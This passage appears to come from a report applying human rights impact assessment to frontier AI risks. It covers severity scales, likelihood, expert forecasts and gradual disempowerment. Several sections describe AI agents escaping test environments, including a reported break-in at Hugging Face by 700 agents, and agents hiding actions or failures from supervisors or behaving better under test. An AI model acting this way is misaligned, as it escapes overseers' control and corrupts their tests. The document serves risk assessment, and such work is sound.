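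The wording of the top grades is also a problem. The Danish scale gives an A to any impact that "may cause death", and almost any widely used chatbot may cause a death somehow. A literal reading therefore gives the top grade to both a routine product and a weapon of mass destruction.

BSR's two highest levels of scale depend on how long the harm lasts. A slight but permanent hearing loss is irreversible and belongs on level 5, while a disabling illness with full recovery is serious and belongs on level 3, though few patients would rank them that way. Permanence counts again under remediability, so an assessor who adds up the scores gives it double weight. This raises the scores of catastrophes and all other permanent harms equally.

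### Irremediability

Irremediability covers both how easily somebody can mitigate or remedy an impact and whether the damage itself is beyond repair. A comparison of terms by Götzmann and colleagues shows that environmental assessors often treat these as separate questions.

In AI cases, the cause of a harm can be reversible when the harm itself is not, or the other way around. After a cyberattack on a power grid, engineers might restore electricity within days, but they cannot bring back the patients who died in the meantime. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it, criminals might use the model for small frauds whose victims a bank can fully repay, but the developer can never withdraw the copies, so the frauds continue. BSR notes that developers of open models are less able than others to add safeguards after release.

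Severe forms of loss of control score high on both questions. The source of the harm continues, and no remedy can bring back the people the system kills. In the extreme case, nobody would survive to provide or receive a remedy.

Remediability also depends on context. Someone whose telephone number leaks can end the nuisance by changing it, but a leaked address can allow a government to find a dissident. BSR therefore had the same difficulty judging remediability across the value chain as it had judging scale.

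Under the Danish scale, the grade also depends on the people and companies involved. Kernell and Veiberg ask whether the affected group accepts the proposed remedy, whether the company's business partner can deliver it, and whether anything can replace what people have lost. A company can change some of these facts beforehand. For example, manual controls for a power grid or offline copies of hospital records would make some of the damage from a cyberattack easier to repair. Such preparation can't remedy deaths, but it can reduce the number of people who suffer irremediable harm.

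### The ceiling

Under both rating systems, any scenario in which people die gets the top grade for scale and irremediability. A single suicide encouraged by a chatbot therefore scores the same as human extinction on two of the three criteria, and only the grade for scope differs.

Scope cannot distinguish between the largest disasters, because its top level has no upper limit. If a pathogen killed nearly everyone in a city of a million people, and the assessor took the city as the relevant population, the outbreak would score 5 on every criterion of BSR's scale. Human extinction would get the same scores, although it would kill about 8,000 times as many people. On the Danish scale, each would get three As.

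A developer that defines catastrophe by a single threshold, such as a number of deaths, cannot use that threshold to rank the events above it. A survey has the same problem if its most serious answer covers everything beyond a certain point.

One repair is to add levels to scope, each ten times as large as the one below. Ten levels would run from fewer than ten deaths to more than a billion, with an eleventh for extinction because no survivors would remain to rebuild. The company would lose the convenient match with its five-point business risk system. It would also need to avoid adding the scope level to the scores for scale and irremediability, because a tenfold increase in deaths isn't comparable to a step from "lasting" to "irreversible".

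A severity scale should put the destruction of a city and the end of humanity at different levels, since an assessor can tell them apart without any estimate. Defenders of a short scale can fairly object to narrower bands, because an assessor cannot say whether an engineered pathogen would kill one million people or fifty million, and a precise grade would only hide the guess. That uncertainty is a reason to record a range of levels instead of one.

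The Guiding Principles do not require a five-point scale or any other. They treat severity as relative to the other impacts on the list, and Götzmann and colleagues stress that no universal threshold exists. When two impacts both get the top score, the assessor can compare them and explain in a sentence which is worse. The ceiling on scores is therefore a fault in the forms practitioners use, and a careful assessor can work around it. It does the most damage when a company feeds the scores into a spreadsheet and nobody reads the entries behind them.

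### Measuring severity from a model's outputs

Computer scientists have tried to replace some of this judgement with measurement. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, propose a three-stage method. The evaluator picks a task in which a model's output could harm someone's rights, designs measures of scale, scope and likelihood for that task, and then interprets the results for each right separately. The paper leaves remediability out of the measurements and considers it only at the last stage, because it depends on what the person or organisation using the model can do after a mistake.

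Raman and colleagues tested the method on news headlines. In a presidential debate in September 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The researchers collected articles about the claim from 14 news organisations and had five models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI write headlines for them, using 12 variants of the instruction. Newer models have since replaced these five.

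For the right of access to information, scale depended on how a headline treated the false rumour. Headlines that repeated or implied it without correction were rated most severe, and those that explicitly called it false were rated least severe. The share of headlines in each category was used to measure likelihood. Scope depended on how often uncorrected headlines mentioned Haitians, immigrants or migrants, because those people would suffer most from the rumour.

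Of the headlines, 53.3 per cent corrected the claim explicitly, 28.2 per cent did so by implication, and 18.5 per cent failed to correct it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed least often, at 13.8 per cent, and Meta's LLaMA 4 Maverick most often, at 24.8 per cent. But when Claude failed, it named the ethnic group in 72.8 per cent of those headlines, more than any other model. Claude therefore had the lowest likelihood of harm but, by this measure, the largest scope. A single score would have hidden that difference, which is a good argument for assessing the criteria separately.

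For freedom of thought, Raman and colleagues measured whether a model shifted a headline to the political left or right of the original. The models significantly exaggerated the original slant in 3.0 per cent of cases and reversed it in 0.2 per cent. They still graded the likelihood of harm to this right as high, citing exaggeration by Google's model in particular and how often the models added references to ethnic identity. The measurements informed that grade but did not determine it, so the last stage still relied on the judgement that the method was meant to constrain.

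Under the Guiding Principles, "scope" is the number of people affected, whereas here it is the rate at which headlines mention a group. That may be a reasonable stand-in in a study of headlines, but it cannot show whether a harm reaches a thousand people or a billion.

Scoring a model's output suits harms that occur when somebody reads it, such as the damage done by a misleading headline. Advice on growing a virus may be the same whether a vaccine researcher or a murderer reads it, and a score for the text cannot account for what that person does next. It is also impossible to tell from the text whether an attack would kill a thousand people or a million.

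Loss of control is harder to test for, because it would arise from an AI agent's actions during a long task on connected computers, perhaps together with other agents. A test of a few hundred tasks would also be very unlikely to detect a dangerous act that occurs once in ten million.

Raman and colleagues say that they kept the study narrow on purpose and that their measures would need substantial adaptation for other fields, so none of this is a criticism of their work. Some of their approach can still provide evidence about one step in the series of events that could lead to a catastrophe. For example, a developer can measure how often a model gives an untrained person expert-quality laboratory advice, and use the result in the entry on biological misuse.

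Remediability may be easier to measure for loss of control than for headlines, because people's ability to correct an AI agent depends partly on the agent's behaviour, while an editor's ability to correct a headline has little to do with the model that wrote it. A developer can test how often an agent obeys an instruction to stop, or hides its actions from the people supervising it. Good results would not prove that the agent behaves the same way outside the test, but poor results would be a strong reason to give loss of control a high grade for irremediability.

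### Who judges

Principle 18 calls for meaningful consultation with the people a company may affect, and Götzmann and colleagues say that an assessor must establish severity in dialogue with them. In ordinary industries, this requires a lot of travel. An earlier edition of the toolbox, *Human Rights Impact Assessment Guidance and Toolbox* (Götzmann, Bansal and colleagues, 2016), describes assessments of the food company Nestlé in which a team typically spent two or three weeks in one country and held 70 to 80 interviews with managers, workers, villagers, suppliers and local organisations.

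An AI developer cannot interview everyone a pandemic might kill. Like BSR, Kernell and Veiberg accept input from representatives instead of the people affected when an assessment is made before a product exists. BSR consulted academics, technical experts and digital rights organisations for its value chain assessment.

Catastrophic risks make it easier to find affected people to consult, because when everyone is at risk, the developer only has to choose a good sample. Its own employees would be a bad sample, even though they are also at risk, because most of them are well paid to build the technology. A few dozen people drawn by lot from several countries would be better, especially if some came from places with few doctors or unreliable electricity. They would need time and neutral information, since most people have never thought about how an AI system might escape its operators' control.

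When a company consults the public, its choice of questions matters as much as its choice of people. Members of the public can say how they would live through three weeks without electricity, which losses money could make up for, and which services they could not do without. Those answers bear directly on scale and irremediability, but the public cannot judge whether a model gives useful advice on growing a virus. One of the Danish tests for irremediability is whether the affected group accepts the remedy, and no outside expert can answer that for the group.

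A description of exactly how a model helps someone make a pathogen is too dangerous to publish because it could help the next attacker. People can judge severity without it. A nurses' union needs to know how many patients might arrive, how quickly, and whether the disease would infect staff, but not the pathogen's name or how to make it. The company can publish the consequences and share the method only with a small group of vetted specialists.

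A company can also use secrecy as an excuse to withhold whatever embarrasses it. An independent reviewer with access to the full assessment could say publicly whether the short version is fair and whether the company removed anything for reasons other than safety. Outsiders currently have little to check. When BSR released its value chain assessment in February 2025, it observed that few human rights assessments of AI had been published in full.

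One argument for leaving severity to experts altogether is that people often do not know that a product has harmed them. Kernell and Veiberg describe users who trust a platform's promise to anonymize their data, although somebody could still identify them from it, and others who believe that a platform is suppressing their posts when the posts are just unpopular. They conclude that an assessor should take people's perceptions into account without treating them as decisive. With catastrophic AI risks, the gap in knowledge is even wider, and films may shape public opinion more than evidence does.

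Experts who consult only each other miss information they can't get any other way. An infectious disease specialist can estimate how many people would fall ill, but may never think of the man who can't quarantine because he alone looks after his disabled brother. Experts on AI risk also tend to know one another and read the same papers. Allison-Hope warns that blind spots and groupthink stop assessors from seeing possible futures, and a panel of like-minded specialists is likely to have both.

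How much the lack of consultation matters depends on the scenario. The death of everyone alive is as grave and irreversible as a harm can be, and no consultation is needed to establish that. Severity is much less obvious when AI systems take control without killing anyone. Some people might consider permanent rule by AI systems an acceptable trade for comfort, while others might think it worse than a disaster that kills thousands but leaves the survivors free. Technical expertise does not settle that disagreement, so a grade from experts alone would mostly reflect their own preferences.

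## Judging likelihood without a track record

An assessor who has graded a scenario as severe still has to judge how likely it is. A company can count complaints about a faulty product, but no AI system is known to have caused a pandemic or permanently escaped human control, so there are no cases to count. The guidance on the Guiding Principles gives likelihood less weight than risk managers usually do.

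### The low-probability rule

The UN human rights office stated the rule three times in the United Nations Interpretive Guide. In question 37, on assessing impacts, it wrote that if an impact has low probability but high severity, "the former does not offset the latter". In question 88, on setting priorities, it wrote that low probability "alone cannot justify reducing the priority of efforts to mitigate the risk". At the end of the chapter, it included a checklist question for managers on whether their systems make a severe potential impact "a priority for action, regardless of its probability".

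Because of the word "alone" in question 88, a company can still cite low probability together with another reason for waiting. The office names the most important one, which is that someone could put the harm right afterwards. A developer might therefore postpone work on an unlikely billing error that would overcharge millions of customers, because it could refund them, but it could not use that reason to postpone work on an unlikely pandemic. The checklist does not include this exception, but it is only a prompt for managers, and "a priority" is weaker than "the first priority".

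In its list of key concepts, the office also says that probability may help set the order of work "in some circumstances". It refers readers to its definition of a severe impact, which does not mention probability. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework is clearer because it ranks impacts by severity first and likelihood second. Under the two documents together, likelihood is mainly a way to rank impacts of similar severity.

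In ordinary industries, this rule corrects a mistake. Suppose a clothing factory has locked fire exits and also pays its workers late. A fire is unlikely in any given year but the late wages are certain, so a manager who gives likelihood as much weight as severity may deal with the wages first. Under the rule, the manager unlocks the exits first, and hardly anyone would object. But everybody accepts that factories can burn down, and an insurer could roughly estimate the risk. The office's three statements don't address harms whose possibility is in dispute.

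### Where an unlimited rule leads

No harm to living people is graver, more widespread or harder to repair than human extinction. If probability never counts, every imaginable extinction scenario outranks every present harm. For example, someone could propose that a chatbot might write a sentence that drives all its readers to suicide, but not before they pass it on, until nobody is left. The developer would have to work on this before fixing a hiring tool that is turning away qualified applicants today. It would then have to work on the next such scenario, and people can invent these faster than a company can investigate them.

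The company also can't use the unlimited rule to decide what to do. For any scenario in which releasing a model kills everyone, someone can invent another in which withholding it kills everyone, perhaps because the model would have found the cure for a future plague. Both outcomes are equally severe, so the company could only choose between them by comparing their probabilities.

Philosophers call a milder version of this problem Pascal's mugging, a name coined in 2007 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to bring him an enormous reward the next day. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false. But if he multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and picks the option with the highest total, he will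 hand over his wallet once the mugger promises a large enough reward.

A theory that accepts such bargains is called fanatical, and fanaticism has serious defenders. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Hayden Wilkinson, 2022) and *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, 2024) examine an argument that goes roughly as follows. Most people would exchange the certainty of saving one life for a 99.9 per cent chance of saving a million. They would then accept a slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more, and so on. If each exchange is an improvement, then a minute chance of saving an astronomical number must be better than saving one person for certain. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must either refuse one of the exchanges, and so hold that no number of additional lives makes up for a tiny loss of probability, or deny that a series of improvements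 adds up to an improvement.

This argument is much weaker in a human rights assessment, because the number of possible deaths is limited. If the entry for extinction counts the people alive at the time, as human rights law suggests, the worst possible event kills a little over eight billion. At a probability of one in ten billion, that is about 0.8 expected deaths. A fault that will certainly kill 100 people is worse by this measure, but a rule that ignores probability would still put extinction first. An assessor can avoid this problem by considering probability, without settling the debate on fanaticism.

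The legal scholar Cass Sunstein tried to give catastrophes special weight without this result. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), he argued that precautions against worst cases make sense for three reasons. People often fail to grasp how much even a small chance of an enormous loss should count. Politicians put off measures whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. And nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some dangers, so waiting for reliable probabilities means never acting. In his work on precaution, Sunstein also insists that regulators consider what their measures cost and whether they create new dangers.

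A company can adopt much of Sunstein's principle. The UN human rights office's ban on cost-benefit calculation concerns costs to the company, so the company can still consider whether a precaution would hurt other people, such as patients who would lose a useful medical tool. But the principle doesn't settle which imagined disasters should count as worst cases.

### Which scenarios belong on the list

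The assessor needs some test to limit which scenarios go on the list, because low probability cannot move a scenario far down once it is there.

The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework has such a test. It defines potential impacts as those with "some likelihood of occurring in the future", and adds that they have often occurred before but need not have. A company therefore cannot exclude loss of control merely because it would be new. However, the test is a very weak filter, because a careful person hesitates to give a probability of exactly zero to anything logically possible. On that reading, even the fatal sentence has some likelihood.

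Reasonable foreseeability is a stronger test. The UN human rights office does not state it as a condition for listing an impact, but it comes close in question 40, which concerns a company's suppliers, clients and other partners. It says there that ignorance of an abuse is a poor excuse if the company should reasonably have known of the risk. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the abuse, people will judge the company on how well and how quickly it responds. The office also describes due diligence as what a "reasonable and prudent enterprise" would do in its circumstances. One could easily infer that a company need not plan for dangers that no prudent developer would foresee. The test is also close to the standard that General Comment 36 sets for states.

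How much a company can foresee depends on what it knows. A frontier developer employs people to study how its models might escape control, so it should foresee more than a shop that pays to use one of those models for customer service. But a warning alone is not enough to make a harm foreseeable, because anyone can issue one.

Some assessors therefore ask for an identifiable causal pathway from the model to the harm. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, recommends tracing step by step how a model's characteristics could lead to an injury. No UN text requires this for listing an impact. The commentary to Principle 18 gives the approach some support, since under it a company typically projects how its activity could harm the people it has identified.

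Critics of extinction warnings make a similar demand. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, adds that making a virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and that one misplaced piece ruins it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much smarter system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work.

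This exchange shows that the pathway test can be applied too strictly or too loosely. If the assessor demands evidence for every step, loss of control stays off the list until it has happened. If the assessor accepts any coherent story, Larsen's qualifies, but so does the fatal sentence. A workable version requires evidence that the early steps are possible and a statement of what would make the later ones less credible. The fatal sentence fails this version because no text has ever had anything like that effect, while loss of control passes because AI agents have already broken out of test environments. The entry should then include Xing's objection as a reason to give the biological route a low probability, along with the laboratory results that would weaken or strengthen that objection.

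The test should be whether a harm is foreseeable, and the main evidence should be the pathway to it. The assessor should apply this test to a whole class of scenarios. Otherwise a company could divide loss of control into twenty paths, give each a chance of one in 100,000, and dismiss them all, although together they come to about one in 5,000. Scenarios that fail the test should go on a separate watch list, which the company reviews when new evidence arrives.

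A fixed minimum probability would be simpler, but no text on the Guiding Principles supplies one, and it might not shorten the list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that experts judged all 24 risks they assessed more than 5 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes.

### What forecasters think

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected the answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The commentator Hanania points out in *Which Experts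 Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the answers varied widely, with a quarter of respondents saying 1 per cent or less and another quarter saying 25 per cent or more.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records on shorter-range predictions) about more precisely defined events. A catastrophe meant that more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died by the end of it, directly because of AI. The experts gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant until 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by then.

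| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction or similar loss of power, no deadline | 10% |
| Experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| The same experts | AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% if slow, 5% if rapid |
| The same experts | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
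| The same experts | AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% |

The two 10 per cent figures measure different things. A permanent loss of power in which nobody died would count in the first survey but not in the second. A plague that killed a billion people would count in the second, but not necessarily in the first. An assessor who uses either figure in an entry has to include its definition.

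The number also depends heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered a close variant of the AI Impacts question. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, against 16.2 per cent among the researchers surveyed in 2023. People who attend an event about extinction presumably worry about it more than most. AI Impacts has a milder form of the same problem. It invited 19,874 researchers in 2024, and about one in ten replied. It suspects that too few of them worked at frontier companies, which now publish less in the places where it finds names. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the previous round because he thought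 the questions promoted the idea of an existential threat. However, Korzekwa and his co-authors checked that round for response bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates.

Wording also affects the answers. In the 2024 survey, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect it to be possible to automate every occupation until 2098. The two questions sound nearly alike. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the documented biases of expert surveys. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it gave randomly chosen respondents different versions of the extinction question in 2023, and that the median was 5 or 10 per cent for each version. This shows that small changes in phrasing have little effect on the answers, but it doesn't address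 Dietterich's objection to asking such questions at all.

A survey that starts with a different question can leave a different impression. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them and heard "a very different story" from the warnings of extinction. The two results could both be right, because a researcher can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still spend more time worrying about disinformation.

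No one has a record of correct forecasts about human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). A low forecast may assume that other people will act. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could reach a tenth of the population. Because these respondents assumed that precautions would be taken, a developer cannot use their forecasts to justify skipping them.

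This evidence is weak, but it is enough for the test of entry. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' 2 per cent estimate for slow progress is about one in 3,700 a year. US nuclear regulators use one in 10,000 a year as a benchmark for damage to a reactor's core, an accident that may kill no one. If the experts are too pessimistic by a factor of 100, there is still about a one in 370,000 chance each year of an event that kills at least 800 million people, or roughly 2,000 expected deaths a year. The mugger's promise is far less likely to come true than that. Someone who thinks the true figure is a million times lower will not be persuaded, but that person needs an argument for such confidence.

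All of these forecasts concern AI in general. They don't separate misuse from loss of control or show how much of the danger comes from one company's next model, so the developer needs its own evidence to estimate that share.

### Testing a model and modelling an accident

Developers rely mostly on capability evaluations, which record how often a model succeeds at dangerous or related tasks. These are fairly easy to run and show whether one step in a chain leading to harm is possible. Caputo and colleagues list several weaknesses. A result is a lower bound on what the model can do, because later users may get more out of it. A model that is poor at most of a subject can still be excellent at the one part an attacker needs. Testing the model alone also leaves out the people who might misuse it. Governments are better placed than companies to learn what terrorist groups can do, so the memo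 suggests that bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute supply that information.

A model that passes every test may still fail often in use. If a model passes all of n independent tests, then with 95 per cent confidence its failure rate is below about 3/n. After a thousand such tests, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures a day for an agent that does a million tasks a day. This bound holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model does not behave better when it detects a test.

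Probabilistic risk assessment uses such results in a wider calculation. Engineers developed it for spacecraft and nuclear plants, where they could not wait for accidents to happen before estimating how likely they were. They break an accident into a sequence of events, estimate the probability of each event given those before it, and multiply the probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to general-purpose models. Assessors trace paths forward from what a model can do and backward from the harms they fear, and they record the assumptions and evidence behind each estimate. Where there is no history, they place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude.

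An invented example for biological misuse shows how this works:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts to use the model, per year | 0.1 | 1 |
| The model supplies the missing advice despite its safeguards | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| The attacker then makes a working pathogen | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| The release then causes mass deaths | 1 in 10 | Near certain |

Multiplying down the columns gives a likelihood between one in a million and one in a hundred a year. Each step is uncertain by only a factor of ten, but the result is uncertain by a factor of 10,000. Multiplying all the low values or all the high values exaggerates the spread if the errors are unrelated. But they may well be related, since an attacker clever enough to get past the safeguards is probably also better at laboratory work.

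The individual rows are informative even though the overall range is so wide. The company can measure the likelihood of the second step with evaluations and reduce it with better safeguards. Biologists can debate the likelihood of the third, to which Xing's objection applies. If better safeguards lower the likelihood of the second step to between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, the whole range falls by a factor of 100, whatever the values in the other rows.

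The method is harder to apply to AI than to a reactor. Engineers can use the failure rates of pumps and valves to calculate how often a power station fails, but a neural network has no parts of that kind. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call risk modelling for frontier AI "nascent" compared with other dangerous industries. They describe one promising approach, which starts from how often an attack succeeds without AI and uses benchmark scores to estimate how much a model adds. Researchers have applied it to nine cybersecurity risks. Loss of control has no such baseline, because nobody has lost control of a machine like this before. It may also involve a family of scenarios that affect one another rather than a single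 typical one.

A very low result should therefore arouse suspicion. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained why in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). An assessment gives the probability of disaster if its reasoning is sound, but the reasoning may contain a mistake:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a developer calculates the risk of disaster as one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the risk is at least one in a million, a thousand times the developer's figure. For a young method applied to a new technology, a one in a thousand chance of error is an optimistic estimate.

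Where numerical estimates would mean too little, Caputo and colleagues recommend using representative scenarios instead. A system then moves into a higher risk category if a harm partly appears, and into the highest if it fully appears. This suits loss of control better than invented numbers do, and it requires the company to decide in advance which events would count as a partial appearance.

### Incidents as evidence

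The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the most important such event so far. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that 700 agents were involved and that they were trying to solve a problem. They did limited damage compared with any catastrophe on an assessor's list.

In its Interpretive Guide, the UN human rights office calls an actual impact "an important indicator of potential impact". The incident showed that agents would leave a controlled environment without instructions to do so, work together in large numbers, and break into a real company, all of which a sceptic could doubt before July. It provides much less evidence on whether agents could stay out of reach for months, defeat people who were trying hard to shut them down, or cause deaths. The critics in Scripps News say the missing step is how software would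 get from hacking computers to killing people in the physical world.

Bayes' rule describes how far such an event should move an estimate. The odds after the event equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely the event was in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not. If it was three times as likely, a person who started at 0.1 per cent should move to about 0.3 per cent, and a person who started at 20 per cent to about 43 per cent. They would still disagree widely. Moving from 0.1 to 50 per cent because of one break-in would be an overreaction, but dismissing the break-in because nobody died would also be a mistake.

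An assessor also needs to know how often agents did not escape. One breakout in a hundred comparable runs is far more alarming than one in ten million. The developer knows the number of runs and should include it in the entry. Outsiders rarely have it, and Ziosi and colleagues note that public AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so a count of known cases is probably too low.

Smaller events are better warnings for some dangers than for others. Caputo and colleagues expect minor AI cyberattacks to precede major ones, because attackers will exploit weak systems before they can break into well-defended ones, and because companies already report many attacks. If models grew stronger for several years without a rise in small attacks, that would be a good reason to lower the estimated likelihood of a large one. A lack of small incidents involving biological weapons would be less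 reassuring, since a group could prepare in secret and the release might be its first visible act. For loss of control, a lack of small incidents could even be misleading, if a capable system had learned to hide its failures from the people looking for them.

### Recording disagreement as a range

Even with all this evidence, informed people disagree widely, and an average conceals that. If one expert puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and another at 50 per cent, the ordinary mean is 25 per cent, which neither believes. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for probabilities, is about 2 per cent, so the choice of formula alone changes the answer elevenfold.

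The entry should therefore give a range and explain where it comes from. For a catastrophe caused by AI, it might read: "The median expert forecast for the probability of an event that kills over 10 per cent of people by 2100 is 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Critics consider mass death much less likely because the physical steps are difficult." The assessor should add the spread of individual forecasts, who chose the experts, and evidence from the company's own tests about its share of the risk. The most useful addition is an observation that would narrow the disagreement, such as a trial of whether an untrained person can complete a difficult laboratory procedure with the model's help.

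A company can set a scenario's priority even when the range of probability estimates is wide. If the low end is still high enough for a prudent developer to take the scenario seriously, the scenario belongs on the list, and under the low-probability rule it stays there. Whether the probability is 1 or 25 per cent then matters mainly when the company compares the scenario with others of similar severity. If even the high end is negligible, the scenario goes on the watch list.

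A range is hardest to judge when its top is well above that level and its bottom is below it. Caputo and colleagues suggest safety margins for borderline results, wider where measurement is worse and where the harm would be greater. On that principle, a scenario that might kill billions stays on the list until better evidence brings the top of the range down, while an uncertain but repairable fault can wait for more data. The developer should not set the ends of the range alone. It could always lower the bottom by finding one confident sceptic, just as a campaigner could raise the top by recruiting worried people, so the developer should publish how it chose its experts and let an outside reviewer add others.

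## Assessing societal harms that many actors cause together

An assessor can trace a released pathogen or a break-in by an AI agent to somebody's decision, but other frontier risks have no clear starting point and no single actor behind them. Thousands of employers could each replace a few workers until an entire occupation disappears. Fake text and video could leave voters unable to agree on what happened, although no single fake did the damage. A few companies could gain power that many institutions once shared, through ordinary sales contracts. Most of the acts behind these harms are lawful, and many are harmless alone, so each company can plausibly deny that it caused the result.

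### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power.

The argument starts from the claim that these systems serve people tolerably well today because people influence them. They do so deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems depend on human work. A government funded by taxes on wages, for example, has a reason to keep its workers educated and reasonably content. In the United States, wages and other pay for labour come to about 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending to about 70 per cent, so people supply most of the work and most of the demand. If AI systems did the work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence would shrink. A state that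 taxed AI profits instead of wages would have little incentive to listen to its citizens.

Competition would drive the change even if nobody wanted the outcome, because a firm that kept strict human oversight would lose business to one that did not. The pressure would also grow once people expected software to take over a profession, because fewer would train for it and employers would then need the software more.

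Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich, perhaps through a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. The harsher outcome plainly violates the right to an adequate standard of living. The milder one is a loss of control without bloodshed, which is hard to describe in terms of rights.

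Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would struggle to stop this even if they noticed it, because their means of resistance would weaken together. Companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of that profit on shaping policy and public opinion, and the resulting laws would make them even richer.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the disempowerment scenario implausible because every feedback loop in it makes things worse, whereas societies also slow change through protest, regulation and refusal. He points out that people act on what they expect, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they believe it is failing. The expectation of disempowerment could therefore set off mass opposition long before disempowerment happened. Jedlička still thinks conflict over the approach of advanced AI may be among the most consequential disruptions.

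Kulveit and colleagues show how resistance to gradual disempowerment by AI could fail, but not that it would. The historical record of resistance, however, is less reassuring than it seems. Nineteenth-century factory workers won shorter hours partly because their employers could not run the factories without them, and a strike has no force once the employer no longer needs the strikers. Opposition is therefore most likely to succeed early, while people still have something to withhold. An assessor can treat the early stages of disempowerment as foreseeable and largely reversible, and the final stage as speculative but very hard to undo.

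### How cumulative impact assessment works

Environmental assessors have dealt for decades with harms that many actors cause together, usually on a smaller scale. Suppose ten factories each take 3 per cent of a river's water. No factory dries up the river on its own, but in a dry summer the combined loss of 30 per cent kills the fish that a village lives on. Impacts can also accumulate over time, as when one factory leaks a little metal into the mud every year. They can interact too, as when warm waste water does more damage because the river is low.

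The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, sets out a widely used method in its *Good Practice Handbook* on cumulative impacts (2013). Assessors start with something people value, here the fishery, and examine the combined effect of all the pressures on it, whereas an ordinary assessment starts with a project and examines its effects. They set a boundary in space and time, list the other activities and natural pressures inside it, and establish the fishery's present condition and trend. They then estimate the combined effect and compare it with what the fishery can withstand. After that, the company works out what to do about its own contribution and what it can do only with others.

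An assessment's boundary should depend on what is at risk, so an assessment of factory pollution in a river should cover the whole river basin rather than one factory's site. An assessor who uses the river's current condition as the baseline for a tenth factory will treat the damage from the first nine as natural and find the tenth almost harmless.

Each of these steps is harder when the thing at risk is society itself. A labour market has no clear boundary like that of a watershed, because wages depend on schools, taxes, migration and foreign trade, so nobody can list every contributor. Nobody can observe the same society without AI either, so the baseline is a guess. A biologist can say roughly how much water a fish needs, but nobody knows how far workers' share of income can fall before governments stop listening to them. People also disagree about which changes are losses. A newspaper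 editor may think the move from newspapers to chatbots erodes shared information, while someone the newspapers always ignored may welcome it.

An assessor can avoid much of this by choosing something smaller than society, such as one occupation in one country.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A country has 40,000 professional translators, and a developer sells a model that many of their clients now use.

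| Quantity | Number |
|---|---|
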